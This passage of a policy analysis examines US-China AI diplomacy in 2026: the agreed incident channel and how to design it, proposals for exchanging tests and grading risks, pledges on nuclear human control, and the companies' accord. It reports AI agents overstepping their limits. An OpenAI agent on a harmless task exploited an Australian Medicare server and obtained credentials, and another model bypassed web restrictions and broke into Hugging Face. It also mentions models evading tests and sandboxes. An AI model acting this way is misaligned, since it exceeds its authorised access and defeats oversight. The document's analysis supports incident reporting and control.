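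| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for SI incidents | Agree to establish one for AI incidents |

The most visible difference is the name. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and had begun calling the technology "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use the new term. China's text does not use it. Asked about the change, a foreign ministry spokesperson said China respected the American wording, which does not mean China has adopted it.

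The label could cause confusion later. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, like those the draft treaty of 2025 would forbid, but the White House uses it for AI of every kind. The channel for "SI incidents" is therefore not necessarily limited to the most extreme ones.

Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, so both governments seem to have counted the New York discussion as the first. Their accounts of the channel match completely but give little detail. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other. The texts also do not specify who would answer, how quickly, or when the channel would open.

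China's own list includes an agreement to establish the incident channel, so the Huxiu blogger was wrong to conclude on 28 September that China had accepted the talks but not the channel. His claim that the two sides had not settled who decides what counts as an incident is better supported. He cites American media reports that the United States had in mind only grave threats to national security, such as an AI system attacking critical infrastructure or helping someone to build a biological weapon.

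Some threshold for reporting is necessary, because two governments could not usefully call each other about every incident. The blogger cites a British research group that recorded 1,664 cases of AI systems acting outside human control between February and 9 August 2026, most of which did no real harm. But if Washington alone set the threshold, China might have to report events the United States considered serious while having no say over which American events were reported. He describes such an arrangement as a rope the other side could pull whenever it liked.

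Judging by the reported American examples, the cargo ship incident might not have qualified, because the chatbot didn't attack anything or help anyone build a weapon. It gave a wrong answer, which was dangerous because soldiers were about to act on it. Such a mistake might have gone through military channels instead, which the armed forces were working on separately. According to China's list, the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", and their officials met in early November to discuss faster ways to reach each other.

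On 28 September, at the first regular foreign ministry briefing after the visit, spokesman Guo Jiakun linked the dialogue to making AI beneficial and widely available around the world, according to Zhixinwen's *What did reporters ask at the first briefing after the summit?* (2026). The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports the same briefing. American officials mostly described the dialogue as protection against accidents, and the agreed subject, "risks and benefits", was broad enough to cover both descriptions.

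Analysts judged the visit useful but modest overall. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw the new working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", and so less dependent on the two presidents getting on.

### What each side wanted to discuss

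Bessent described the American agenda on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, he expected the two governments to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of the technology. More than six weeks after the summit, he still described the direct channel for serious incidents as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

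Testing before release matters particularly for open-weight models, which include many of China's best, because nobody can recall them afterwards. But Bessent proposed only that the governments exchange testing methods, not that either should require the tests, see the other's results or delay a model that failed.

China's government published no comparable list. The closest equivalent was *What China and the US will discuss in their November AI dialogue*, an article by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. People involved in the Chinese negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific questions in November. The article proposes three such questions.

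The two sides would first agree on how to classify and grade AI risks, including what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours amount to a serious loss of control. They would then set rules for reporting incidents, including which events to report, how soon, what information to share, and what should happen if one side failed to report. Finally, they would place AI governance in a broader setting where China participates fully and more countries are heard.

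These proposals would make reporting through the incident channel closer to an obligation. Bessent's public remarks left each government free to decide what to report. Under the Chinese commentary's rules, each would have a deadline and could face consequences for missing it. The writer argues that a spoken agreement is not enough, and that without reports the two countries would never build the record of cases they need to understand how the risks are changing. The argument is reasonable, but a government that had just lost control of a secret military system would be tempted to accept the consequences and stay silent. The other government would also struggle to prove that anything had happened.

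The commentary is not official policy, and Chinese negotiators may have asked for less, but the call for wider participation does have official backing. On 16 November a reporter asked foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning about an AI supply-chain agreement the United States had signed with nine other countries. She replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that governments should not divide it along ideological lines or form "closed and exclusive" circles, as Zeng (2026) reported in *Foreign ministry: China and the US are in contact about the leaders' meeting*. Bessent's public agenda included no similar call for wider participation.

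The two agendas are partly compatible. To grade risks in the same way, officials need a common way to measure what a model can do, and exchanging testing methods could help provide one. Shared grades would make it easier to decide which incidents to report. Wider participation is harder to fit in. Discussions of test methods can be technical and private, but each additional government would raise the chance of leaks and add its own views on the definitions.

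Neither side proposed to slow AI down. Bessent made no such commitment in his speech, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), and warned that American and Chinese interests "will not always coincide". In September, China's foreign ministry had dismissed calls to slow frontier models, arguing that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global governance of AI. So although the governments disagreed about chips, who should take part and even what to call the technology, both opposed the kind of limit that the 2025 treaty designs were meant to bring about.

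Trump's position was less fixed. "I don't mind guardrails," he told CBS in early November, six weeks after saying he was reluctant to add any, provided they did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no such restrictions. Some Chinese experts had believed the opposite at the time of the Geneva talks. If Trump would accept guardrails that also applied to China, a mutual arrangement might appeal to him more than a domestic law, though one interview remark is only slight evidence for that.

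At the event where Bessent spoke, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, also argued for working together on AI. He said that cooperation might not solve every problem, but that the two countries could solve none without it.

### Shenzhen in November

Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the AI dialogue. Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control".

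The Chinese account of the meeting includes Trump's remarks on Taiwan and on relations in general, but nothing he said about AI. It also does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel. It records an agreement to draw up an action plan for the "constructive relationship of strategic stability", which could eventually cover AI, but gives no contents or date for the plan.

Bessent announced the most specific result of the month, an agreement between the presidents to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. They presumably reached it in Shenzhen, where they held their only meeting in November. Xi's sentence about human control is compatible with this but much more general. It could refer to a chatbot, a power grid or a missile, and it does not commit China to any particular military practice. Until Beijing describes the military understanding in similar terms, the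 clearest public evidence for it comes from the American side.

*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting amid new friction over American restrictions on AI chips. Trump said he would ask Xi to do more for American farmers. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen, told Ng that both sides might prefer to start with "something relatively easy", such as agriculture, to show results and build trust before moving on to AI and chips.

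The next exchange on AI was due in November. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), it had not taken place by 17 November, and nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. As of early December, there appears to be no public record of a separate round. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the governments may count the talks in Shenzhen, which Bessent was due to attend, as that exchange. Neither government has published any agreement from those talks on testing methods, risk grades or rules for reporting incidents.

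The new Board of Trade, which handles selected trade disputes, moved faster than the AI talks. Trump and Xi discussed it in Beijing in May, their negotiators agreed in New York to put it into operation, and officials held its first meeting by video on 13 November. They also planned a working group on agriculture. The board has a defined job and offers each government results it can present to its public. The AI talks came out of the same summit, but six months later the governments had not published an agenda for them, and the incident channel had no announced staff or opening date. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

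## The coming year: which diplomatic steps are realistic

The United States and China agreed in September to set up an incident channel, so the most realistic task for the coming year is to make it work. Officials still have to decide which events to report, how fast, who answers at each end, what information to pass on and what the receiving government should do with it.

### Designing the incident channel

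Logogram, by two researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, sets out the most detailed public design for a channel through which governments would report AI incidents to each other. Governments would report sudden events in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly or falls into the wrong hands, and which endanger people or property enough to need an urgent, large-scale response. They would not report slow problems, such as a model gradually getting worse at its job. They would also leave out attacks that one government blames on the other, because arguments about blame could quickly end the channel.

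A high threshold keeps the line free for emergencies, but it can miss a series of small events that are significant together. Gomez and Machado recommend in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* that definitions cover patterns of incidents as well as single ones. They also recommend that designers check what data each party has at each stage, because officials cannot apply a threshold that depends on something only the developer knows.

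It is also unclear whose AI the channel covers. Bessent spoke of each government giving notice of serious incidents involving its own models. Lawfare describes a case this would not cover, in which China learns that a leading laboratory in a third country has trained an advanced system that is accumulating resources on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. Beijing would want to call Washington, and the two might have only minutes. Governments could agree to report any serious AI incident they learn of, but doing so would sometimes reveal what their spies had learned about another country's laboratories.

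In another of Lawfare's examples, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and US forces want to tell their Chinese counterparts that its actions are unintended. Godek and Elmgren would adapt existing military channels for incidents like this and leave the rest to a standing dialogue with its own technical, industry and cybersecurity groups.

For the civilian channel, Logogram suggests pairing diplomats with technical staff. The American team could come from the State Department and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main office for testing advanced models. The State Department already runs the American end of the nuclear risk reduction link, with a diplomat as director and a senior military officer as deputy. An AI version could have a deputy from CAISI. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration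 of China (CAC), the country's lead AI regulator.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* gives reasons to doubt that either pairing would run smoothly. CAISI has agreements to test models from five large developers, but all are voluntary and it has no power over releases. In June, officials reportedly told it to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. Bessent leads the talks, but the Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI and his staff is small. China's foreign ministry has neither the technical staff nor the rank to direct the agencies that matter.

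The CAC has more expertise and a short route to Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi, so a warning could reach top leaders quickly. But the reply could be delayed, as it was in 2001, unless duty officers are allowed to respond without waiting for those leaders.

Logogram recommends regular non-emergency exchanges because the easiest way to find out whether the channel works is to use it when nothing is wrong. If a test message sent at a random hour brings a quick reply from someone who can discuss a technical fault, the staffing is adequate. Drills cannot establish whether anyone would reply during a quarrel over Taiwan.

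### The Medicare case under a draft rule

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent working on a harmless task entered non-public parts of a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the agent to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria.

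Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent, which was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models, first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to make the Medicare server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

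OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed the public tip-off inbox of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff read the message the next afternoon. The agency informed the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cyber security, on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September.

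The table compares what happened in Australia with what one possible rule for a US–China channel would have required if the server had belonged to a Chinese government agency. The 24-hour limit resembles the one for the missile launch notices that Washington and Moscow agreed to exchange. According to FAS, those notices had to give the launch and impact areas at least 24 hours ahead.

| Question | Draft rule | What happened in the Medicare case |
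|---|---|---|
| Which events? | Danger to life or property that needs an urgent, large-scale response, or unauthorized entry by an AI system into the other country's government or critical systems | Unauthorized entry into a government server, with no known danger to anyone |
| How fast? | First notice within 24 hours of the developer's discovery, marked as preliminary | At least 29 days after discovery |
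| Who answers? | A duty officer at all hours, with a technical expert on call | Staff who checked a public inbox once a day |
| What information? | Time, systems affected, what the AI did, whether it has stopped, how to block it, a person to call | A five-paragraph email on what the agent had done, with an offer of a briefing |
| What does the recipient do? | Acknowledge within an hour, pass the notice to technical staff, ask questions before assigning blame | Read it after about 36 hours and first asked OpenAI for details after 12 days |

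Logogram's definition alone would not have required anyone to report this incident. It called for no urgent, large-scale response and was unlike the examples American officials reportedly have in mind, such as attacks on critical infrastructure. Yet Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable" (Novaknown, *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later*, 2026), and his government set up a task force. Beijing would be unlikely to have reacted more calmly to an American agent writing files to a Chinese government server. A threshold based only on damage misses some of the events most likely to look like spying, so the draft rule has a separate trigger for unauthorized entry.

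Apparently nobody knew about the intrusion for almost eight weeks, and OpenAI then knew about it for four weeks while Australia did not. The US government could have warned China only after hearing from OpenAI, so the channel depends on what developers must report to their own governments. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), China and the European Union were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI in July 2025. The US executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to let agencies test their strongest models before release but does not require it.

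When the clock starts makes a large difference. If it started with the intrusion, the deadline would have passed before anyone could meet it. If it started when the government found out, a company could withhold the news for a month without breaking the rule. If it started when the developer found out, the rule would have produced a notice by 13 August, four weeks before the email.

Even that version depends on companies reviewing their logs, since a company that never did so would never start the clock. OpenAI found the intrusion because it went back through old runs after its agents had got into Hugging Face's systems in July. Governments would therefore have to require such reviews, which they can do only through domestic rules.

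According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI has said that it wanted to finish investigating before giving the Australian agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The notice was still incomplete despite the wait. In the September email, the company reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, but EconoTimes reported in October that, by OpenAI's own account, the agent had obtained some. A notice sent within a day would probably contain more such mistakes. Both governments would have to expect corrections, or each correction would look like a sign that the original notice was a lie.

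A rival could learn from this episode that one of OpenAI's models could find and use a flaw in a government server without help, that the company was running models with fewer safeguards and live internet access, and that its monitoring had missed an intrusion for weeks. A spy agency might value the last fact most, because it suggests how long other activity could go unnoticed. But the victim needs only the facts listed in the draft rule to repair the damage, so the notice can leave out the model's name, how the company trained it and how staff discovered the intrusion.

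Notices about incidents in third countries carry a different risk. If Washington had told Beijing about the real Medicare incident before Services Australia repaired its server, it would have shown a rival a way into an Australian government system. The notifying government should tell the victim first and wait until the repair is done before telling the other power.

The recipient also reveals something, since a government that asks when an intrusion began has more or less admitted that it did not detect it. And either side could use the channel to pass off a deliberate intrusion as an accident. A notice is more believable if it arrives before the victim has found anything and includes logs that the victim can compare with its own, though neither the timing nor the logs prove that the sender meant no harm.

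Australia was itself to blame for being slow to read the email. The government's inquiry, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, covers how agencies escalate such warnings and share them with each other, and what companies should have to report. Washington and Beijing could each review their own arrangements in the same way before they begin exchanging notices.

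### What thirteen experts thought feasible

Bessent expects the agenda to grow into "new areas of risk management" as AI advances, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A survey Kimmel published in the newsletter ChinaTalk shortly before the September summit gives some idea of which areas are worth trying.

Thirteen people rated twelve possible topics for official talks. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six were involved in Track II work on AI safety. Each person scored every topic from 1 to 5 on feasibility and on value. Feasibility was the chance that government talks could make meaningful progress, despite the many ways such talks have failed. Value was how much the topic mattered for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

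Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation on these topics would be valuable, but they disagreed about how feasible it was. The former officials rated only two topics above 50 per cent for feasibility, which presumably means an average above 3, the midpoint of the scale. These were nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to find and fix security holes in open-source software, the freely available code on which much of the world's computing depends. The Track II group gave higher feasibility scores on nearly every topic and also considered the topics more urgent.

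Four topics led when Kimmel combined value and feasibility:

- the risk that current or near-future models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks specific to non-state groups
- renewed talks on nuclear risk

Software repair passed the officials' feasibility test but is not on this list, probably because respondents thought it less valuable than the weapons topics or because the Track II group was less keen on it.

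Nuclear risk had an obvious advantage because Biden and Xi had already reached some agreement on it. Kimmel says less about why software repair did well, noting only that it might benefit from a statement of principles but would require close cooperation. It probably did well because both countries run much of the same code, so a published repair protects both without either having to limit its own AI.

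The former officials had seen more agreements fail. Kimmel recalls that in 2015 the two governments promised not to conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for their companies' advantage. The promise depended on intent, which neither government would let the other judge, and it did not last. People in unofficial talks have less experience of such failures because nobody asks them to enforce what they agree. They may also know more about the technical subjects on which experts from the two countries already understand each other.

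These results are rough because there were so few respondents. If one of the seven officials had changed a score from 2 to 4, the group's average would have moved by almost 0.3 points. Kimmel found the respondents through professional contacts and referrals, and the officials had all served on the American side. Their scores are a good guide to what experienced American negotiators expect, but Chinese officials might have ranked the topics quite differently.

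Some of the topics came from *Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, a 2025 study by Siddiqui and colleagues at the Oxford Martin School. The study compared policy and company documents from the two countries and found overlapping concerns, including the reliability and transparency of AI systems. This overlap doesn't show that officials could make progress in a meeting, and similar wording can hide different aims. Kimmel notes that when Xi calls for "secure and controllable" AI, he may mean protecting users or protecting China's own technology from foreign threats.

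### Repairing shared software

American developers could take up the software topic without much diplomacy. A developer would run a strong model over widely used open-source code, report any flaws to its maintainers, and help them publish fixes that anyone could install, including in China.

Sharing the repairs with Chinese organizations avoids the dispute over giving them the model itself. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses Mythos to help 150 organizations in 15 countries find their own weaknesses, includes none from China, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. Anthropic's chief executive turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access, and as of July the US government restricted the strongest version to approved American users.

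The sensitive period is before a repair exists, when anyone who knows about the flaw can use it to break in. Intelligence agencies that attack networks as well as defend them have a reason to keep some flaws secret. Suspicion is already high on the Chinese side. Xiao writes that Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude after China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in the model.

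Progress would be fairly easy to measure. Maintainers could record how long it takes to repair a flaw after someone reports it, and how often they accept reports from the other country.

### Exchanging tests and grading risks

The exchange of testing methods that Bessent proposed needs a first topic. At a Brookings event in October, covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested problems that no laboratory has solved. One is how to test a model that may behave differently once it recognizes that it is being tested. Another is how to build a sandbox, a closed environment for running a model safely, that a capable model cannot escape. American companies already face this problem in practice. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude reached outside systems during security tests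 because of mistaken connections to the internet.

The tests themselves are harder to share. Under the June executive order, American agencies are developing a classified test to decide which models have advanced cyber abilities. They keep it secret because the pass mark could reveal what the United States can do in attack and defence. A developer that knew any test's questions could also train a model to give the right answers. Sandbox designs and methods for detecting when a model has recognized a test are safer to exchange, since neither reveals which abilities a government is looking for.

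Access to models could cause another dispute. Asia Society reports that Chinese researchers consider access necessary for a meaningful safety assessment, but officials in Washington can easily take this as a demand for American technology. Open-weight models offer a way around this problem, because an American and a Chinese laboratory could download the same model, test it separately for the same danger and compare results. Matching findings, or an explanation of why they differed, would be useful, and neither laboratory would have to hand over a model.

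Abiri (2026) argues in *What should the China–US AI dialogue discuss next?* that incident notices work only after something has gone wrong, so the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Exchanging testing methods would be a smaller step, but it might give officials a common idea of what a competent test looks like, which they would need before they could require one.

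Shared risk grades would build on the same knowledge. China could start from version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee issued in September 2025. It introduces a system for grading risks and covers both loss of control and cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear misuse. The United States has no public equivalent.

Officials could begin by grading incidents that are already public. Each government would grade the Medicare case, the Hugging Face escape and perhaps twenty others on its own scale, and the two would then compare lists. If they disagreed about most of the cases, they would know not to rely on a shared label such as "serious" in the incident channel. If they graded new cases separately and agreed, that would suggest the scale worked.

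Grades would still reveal useful information to a rival, because a government that knows exactly which intrusions its rival regards as minor can keep its own just below the threshold for a serious one. Who writes the scale also matters. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted in AI Safety in China, supports mutual exchange on incident reports and evaluation methods but says China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone. An American offer to adopt part of the Chinese scale would be a small concession and might help.

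### Rehearsing an accident

Xiao has called for joint or parallel exercises on AI risks. In a joint exercise, officials from both countries play through an imaginary crisis. In a parallel one, each government works through the same written scenario at home, and the two then exchange conclusions. The parallel version is more realistic for 2027, given that the experts at the 2023 workshop thought distrustful rivals would struggle to organize even a simulation.

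A suitable first scenario would be a less dramatic version of the Medicare case. A notice arrives on a Friday evening with two facts missing and one wrong, and the players have to decide whom to wake, what to ask and whether to believe the notice. The exercise would also test whether anyone on duty can read a server log.

Joint exercises reveal how each government makes decisions, including who has authority, how long decisions take and what might provoke retaliation. Military planners would be reluctant to show this to a rival and would have good reason to act out a false version. An exercise about a civilian accident, with no retaliation in the script, reveals less. If the two governments repeated it after some months, they could check whether replies came faster and whether fewer players mistook the accident for an attack.

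### Biological, nuclear and cyber misuse

The subjects with Kimmel's highest combined scores mostly concern weapons in the hands of third parties. Asia Society also thinks these are probably the easiest subjects to start with, because neither government wants knowledge of such weapons to spread. It separates them from cyber operations, which are much more sensitive.

Since April 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration and national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting to find out whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. The agency and the company also developed a classifier, a program that picks out dangerous nuclear questions, and are sharing the method with other developers through an industry body. American officials could explain the method to their Chinese counterparts, who would build their own version with their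 own data. Biologists could likewise share a method for picking out questions about dangerous viruses.

The examples used to build such a filter must stay secret, because a good list of dangerous questions would also show a weapon maker what to learn. Outside testers could check progress with harmless questions that resemble the dangerous ones. If leading models from both countries refused these test questions at similar rates, the exchange would have had some effect on commercial services. It would do much less for open-weight models, since users can remove a filter.

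For cyberattacks, Xiao suggests that the two governments identify categories of critical infrastructure to protect and explore voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled operations. An attack on a listed power station would violate such a list whatever the attacker intended, which is an advantage over the 2015 promise. But the victim would still have to show who was responsible, and a government that names the systems it most wants to protect shows its rival where an attack would do serious damage. The evidence of success would be a lasting fall in attacks on the listed targets, but this would take years to establish and the data would cover only detected attacks.

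Recent revelations of Chinese operations against American infrastructure make a cyber list unlikely in the coming year. Cooperation against AI-enabled fraud, which Xiao also proposes, is more likely because the culprits are usually criminals whom both governments would like to catch.

Xiao thinks protecting children and preparing workers for AI may be the least sensitive subjects. Talks on them could help officials get to know each other. But these subjects have little to do with accidents or weapons, so officials who meet only a few times a year should not devote many meetings to them.

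### Extending the Lima statement

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University has proposed two ways to build on the 2024 promise to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Other nuclear states, including Britain, France and Russia, could join it, and China and the United States could add detail on how they assess and control the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. He considers a total ban on AI in those systems unrealistic and suggests agreeing on red lines instead.

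Britain and France should be easy to bring in, because they made a broader promise of their own in 2022. Russia is the most important of the three to add, but relations with Moscow could delay the whole effort if Washington and Beijing waited for it to join. The two governments could instead invite others to make matching statements whenever they were ready. Each new statement would be visible progress, though only in what governments were willing to say.

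A more detailed commitment would do more to prevent a mistaken launch. For example, the two governments could each promise that people will check any AI-generated warning against a separate source before it reaches a leader. Neither could verify that the other kept this promise, and even explaining the checks could expose weaknesses in an early-warning system, such as how many sensors it relies on or how long confirmation takes. Officials could limit themselves to principles at first, and exchange accounts of past false alarms that are already public.

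Before either extension, Washington and Beijing could take the smaller step of publishing a short joint text of their November understanding on military decisions, which would show whether they mean the same thing by it. If they could not agree on a text, there would be little point in asking Russia to sign.

### Objections to holding talks

Some American critics think even these steps would do more harm than good, partly because talks could leak know-how, especially if engineers from the leading companies attend. That risk is real for test questions, unpatched software flaws and anything about how a developer trains its models. It is much smaller for a telephone number, a list of graded public incidents or a patch that anyone can download. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, recommends "selective sharing", in which the two sides start with limited or already public information and gradually add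 to it.

Kimmel also considers the objection that China gains from delay. Long negotiations preserve the status quo, which probably suits Beijing in some fields. Both governments may also want talks without results, to add to a list of summit achievements, look responsible or put off binding rules. But delay helps a rival only if the other side stops doing something while it waits. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants tighter export controls and still supports narrow talks on safety. If Washington keeps restricting chips and testing models, a slow dialogue mainly takes up its officials' time.

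To help the talks, Xiao recommends avoiding new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round. That is ordinary diplomatic courtesy, and a delay of a few weeks would rarely matter. But with several rounds and summits a year, there might always be one coming up, and an agency could keep postponing a restriction it thought necessary for the sake of the dialogue. Critics could then fairly ask what the country had received in return. Logogram warns that China might also demand concessions just for taking part, and suggests that the best protection is for both governments to believe they need the channel. It cites as some evidence of this China's 2025 emergency plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

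Talks could also become a substitute for action. Ministers can announce a channel and leave it without staff, as the two governments had apparently done by early December. Deadlines would partly address this. If nobody has named contact points by the spring, or if test messages go unanswered, officials and legislators will know that the channel isn't working. Meanwhile, they can continue with domestic measures that are useful whether or not Beijing responds, such as requiring developers to report incidents.

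Former US officials have made a more hard-headed case for talking. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said dialogue gives the United States "visibility into where China is going" with AI (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Without it, she argued, Americans would be less able to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them.

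This should appeal to people who regard the relationship mainly as a contest. Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks, said in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). But Chinese officials can read Chu's remarks too, and can also send people to look for American weaknesses. If each delegation comes mainly to collect intelligence, both will reveal less, and engineers who could have compared notes on containing a runaway agent will be told to say nothing. The argument that talks provide insight is strongest for information that both governments benefit from revealing, such as who is in charge of AI emergencies and what they would regard as an attack.

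## Which states, companies and institutions would need to take part

More restrictive measures usually need more participants. Two governments can run an incident channel between themselves, but they would need other countries' help to control the world's supply of AI chips, because companies in those countries make many of the parts and machines.

| Step | Governments that must agree | Others who must act |
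|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | United States and China | AI developers and cloud companies |
| Shared tests and risk grades | United States and China, with help from others if they want it | Testing institutes and developers |
| Human control of nuclear decisions | United States and China, then the other seven nuclear-armed states | Military commands |
| Limits on training | United States, China, the states that supply chips and machines, and any state that hosts large data centres | Chip makers, machine makers and cloud companies |
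| Limits on research or open-weight releases | Almost every country with capable AI researchers | Universities and model-hosting platforms |

### Inside Washington and Beijing

Even an agreement between two governments depends on several agencies. In Washington, the Treasury leads the talks with China, and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the White House task force on AI. The Commerce Department includes CAISI, which tests models, and the officials who restrict chip sales. The armed forces talk to their Chinese counterparts separately.

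Putting the Treasury in charge gave AI a place in an existing forum, but the talks did not start quickly. In May, according to AI Safety in China, Bessent expected them to begin within four to eight weeks, but the first exchange came about eighteen weeks later.

Finance officials are also less likely than military lawyers to notice when a promise about weapons has changed meaning. AsiaOne quotes Bessent describing the November understanding on military AI in three different ways in one interview. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no major operation should begin without a human. A commander needs to know which rule applies, because a ship's gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile would break a rule about any military decision but not one about major operations.

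Trade negotiators are used to exchanging concessions, so either side might refuse to agree on an alert procedure until it got something on tariffs. The Treasury has no authority over the armed forces, and China's trade officials have none over the People's Liberation Army, which answers to a commission that Xi chairs. So a warning about a stray drone would have to come from people outside the AI talks.

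Bessent and Vice Premier He could keep chairing the talks and leave the details to diplomats, officers and model testers. In the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025), former officials and experts from both countries recommended putting more technical experts on government delegations. They had found that the two countries use "safety" differently. The Chinese term *anquan* covers both safety and security, while Americans use "AI security" mainly for weapons risks, cyber operations and loss of control. The group thought making test methods compatible was a more realistic near-term goal than adopting the same standards.

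CAISI is the obvious American partner for that work, but its place in the Commerce Department is awkward. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Chinese testers would be sharing findings with colleagues of the people who had just restricted their access to computing power. CAISI's nearest Chinese counterpart is a network of research institutes rather than a single laboratory.

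A president can set up a phone line without Congress, but Congress matters much more for the information shared over it, because only a law can firmly oblige American companies to report incidents to the federal government. Congress also controls CAISI's budget, and a formal treaty would need the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting. A president can avoid that vote by making a political commitment, as Biden did in Lima, but the next president can drop it just as easily.

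### What companies know

Developers usually learn about an incident before any government does, because they have the logs. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model bypassed an internal mechanism meant to keep it off the web, then broke into Hugging Face's systems. A duty officer in Washington would have had to ask OpenAI before explaining this to Beijing or saying whether it might happen again.

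The main arrangement between the White House and the developers is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Jensen Huang signed for Nvidia, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for SpaceX, Dario Amodei for Anthropic and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg drafted it after a conversation with the Speaker of the House at the state dinner for Xi. The accord is one page long and has no penalties.

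The companies promised to build internal controls that track dangerous abilities and block cyberattacks, give a dedicated team responsibility for those controls, hire an external auditor, and have an independent committee of the board review the results. Deutscher notes that several of the companies' practices already fit this description.

The text had no timetable, but in early December the companies agreed on dates with the task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its safety team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

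The accord does not give Washington the information it would need to warn another government. The auditor's findings go to the company's own board, and none of the four practices requires a company to tell the government about an incident. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's security team knew about the intrusion four weeks before the company told Australia. Another internal team and an outside auditor would not have obliged OpenAI to notify anyone sooner. No federal law requires companies to report such incidents, and reports under state laws go to state officials.

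Microsoft and Amazon also did not sign the accord, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to it. Both companies rent out vast amounts of computing power, so their staff might be the first to see an agent copying itself between customers' machines.

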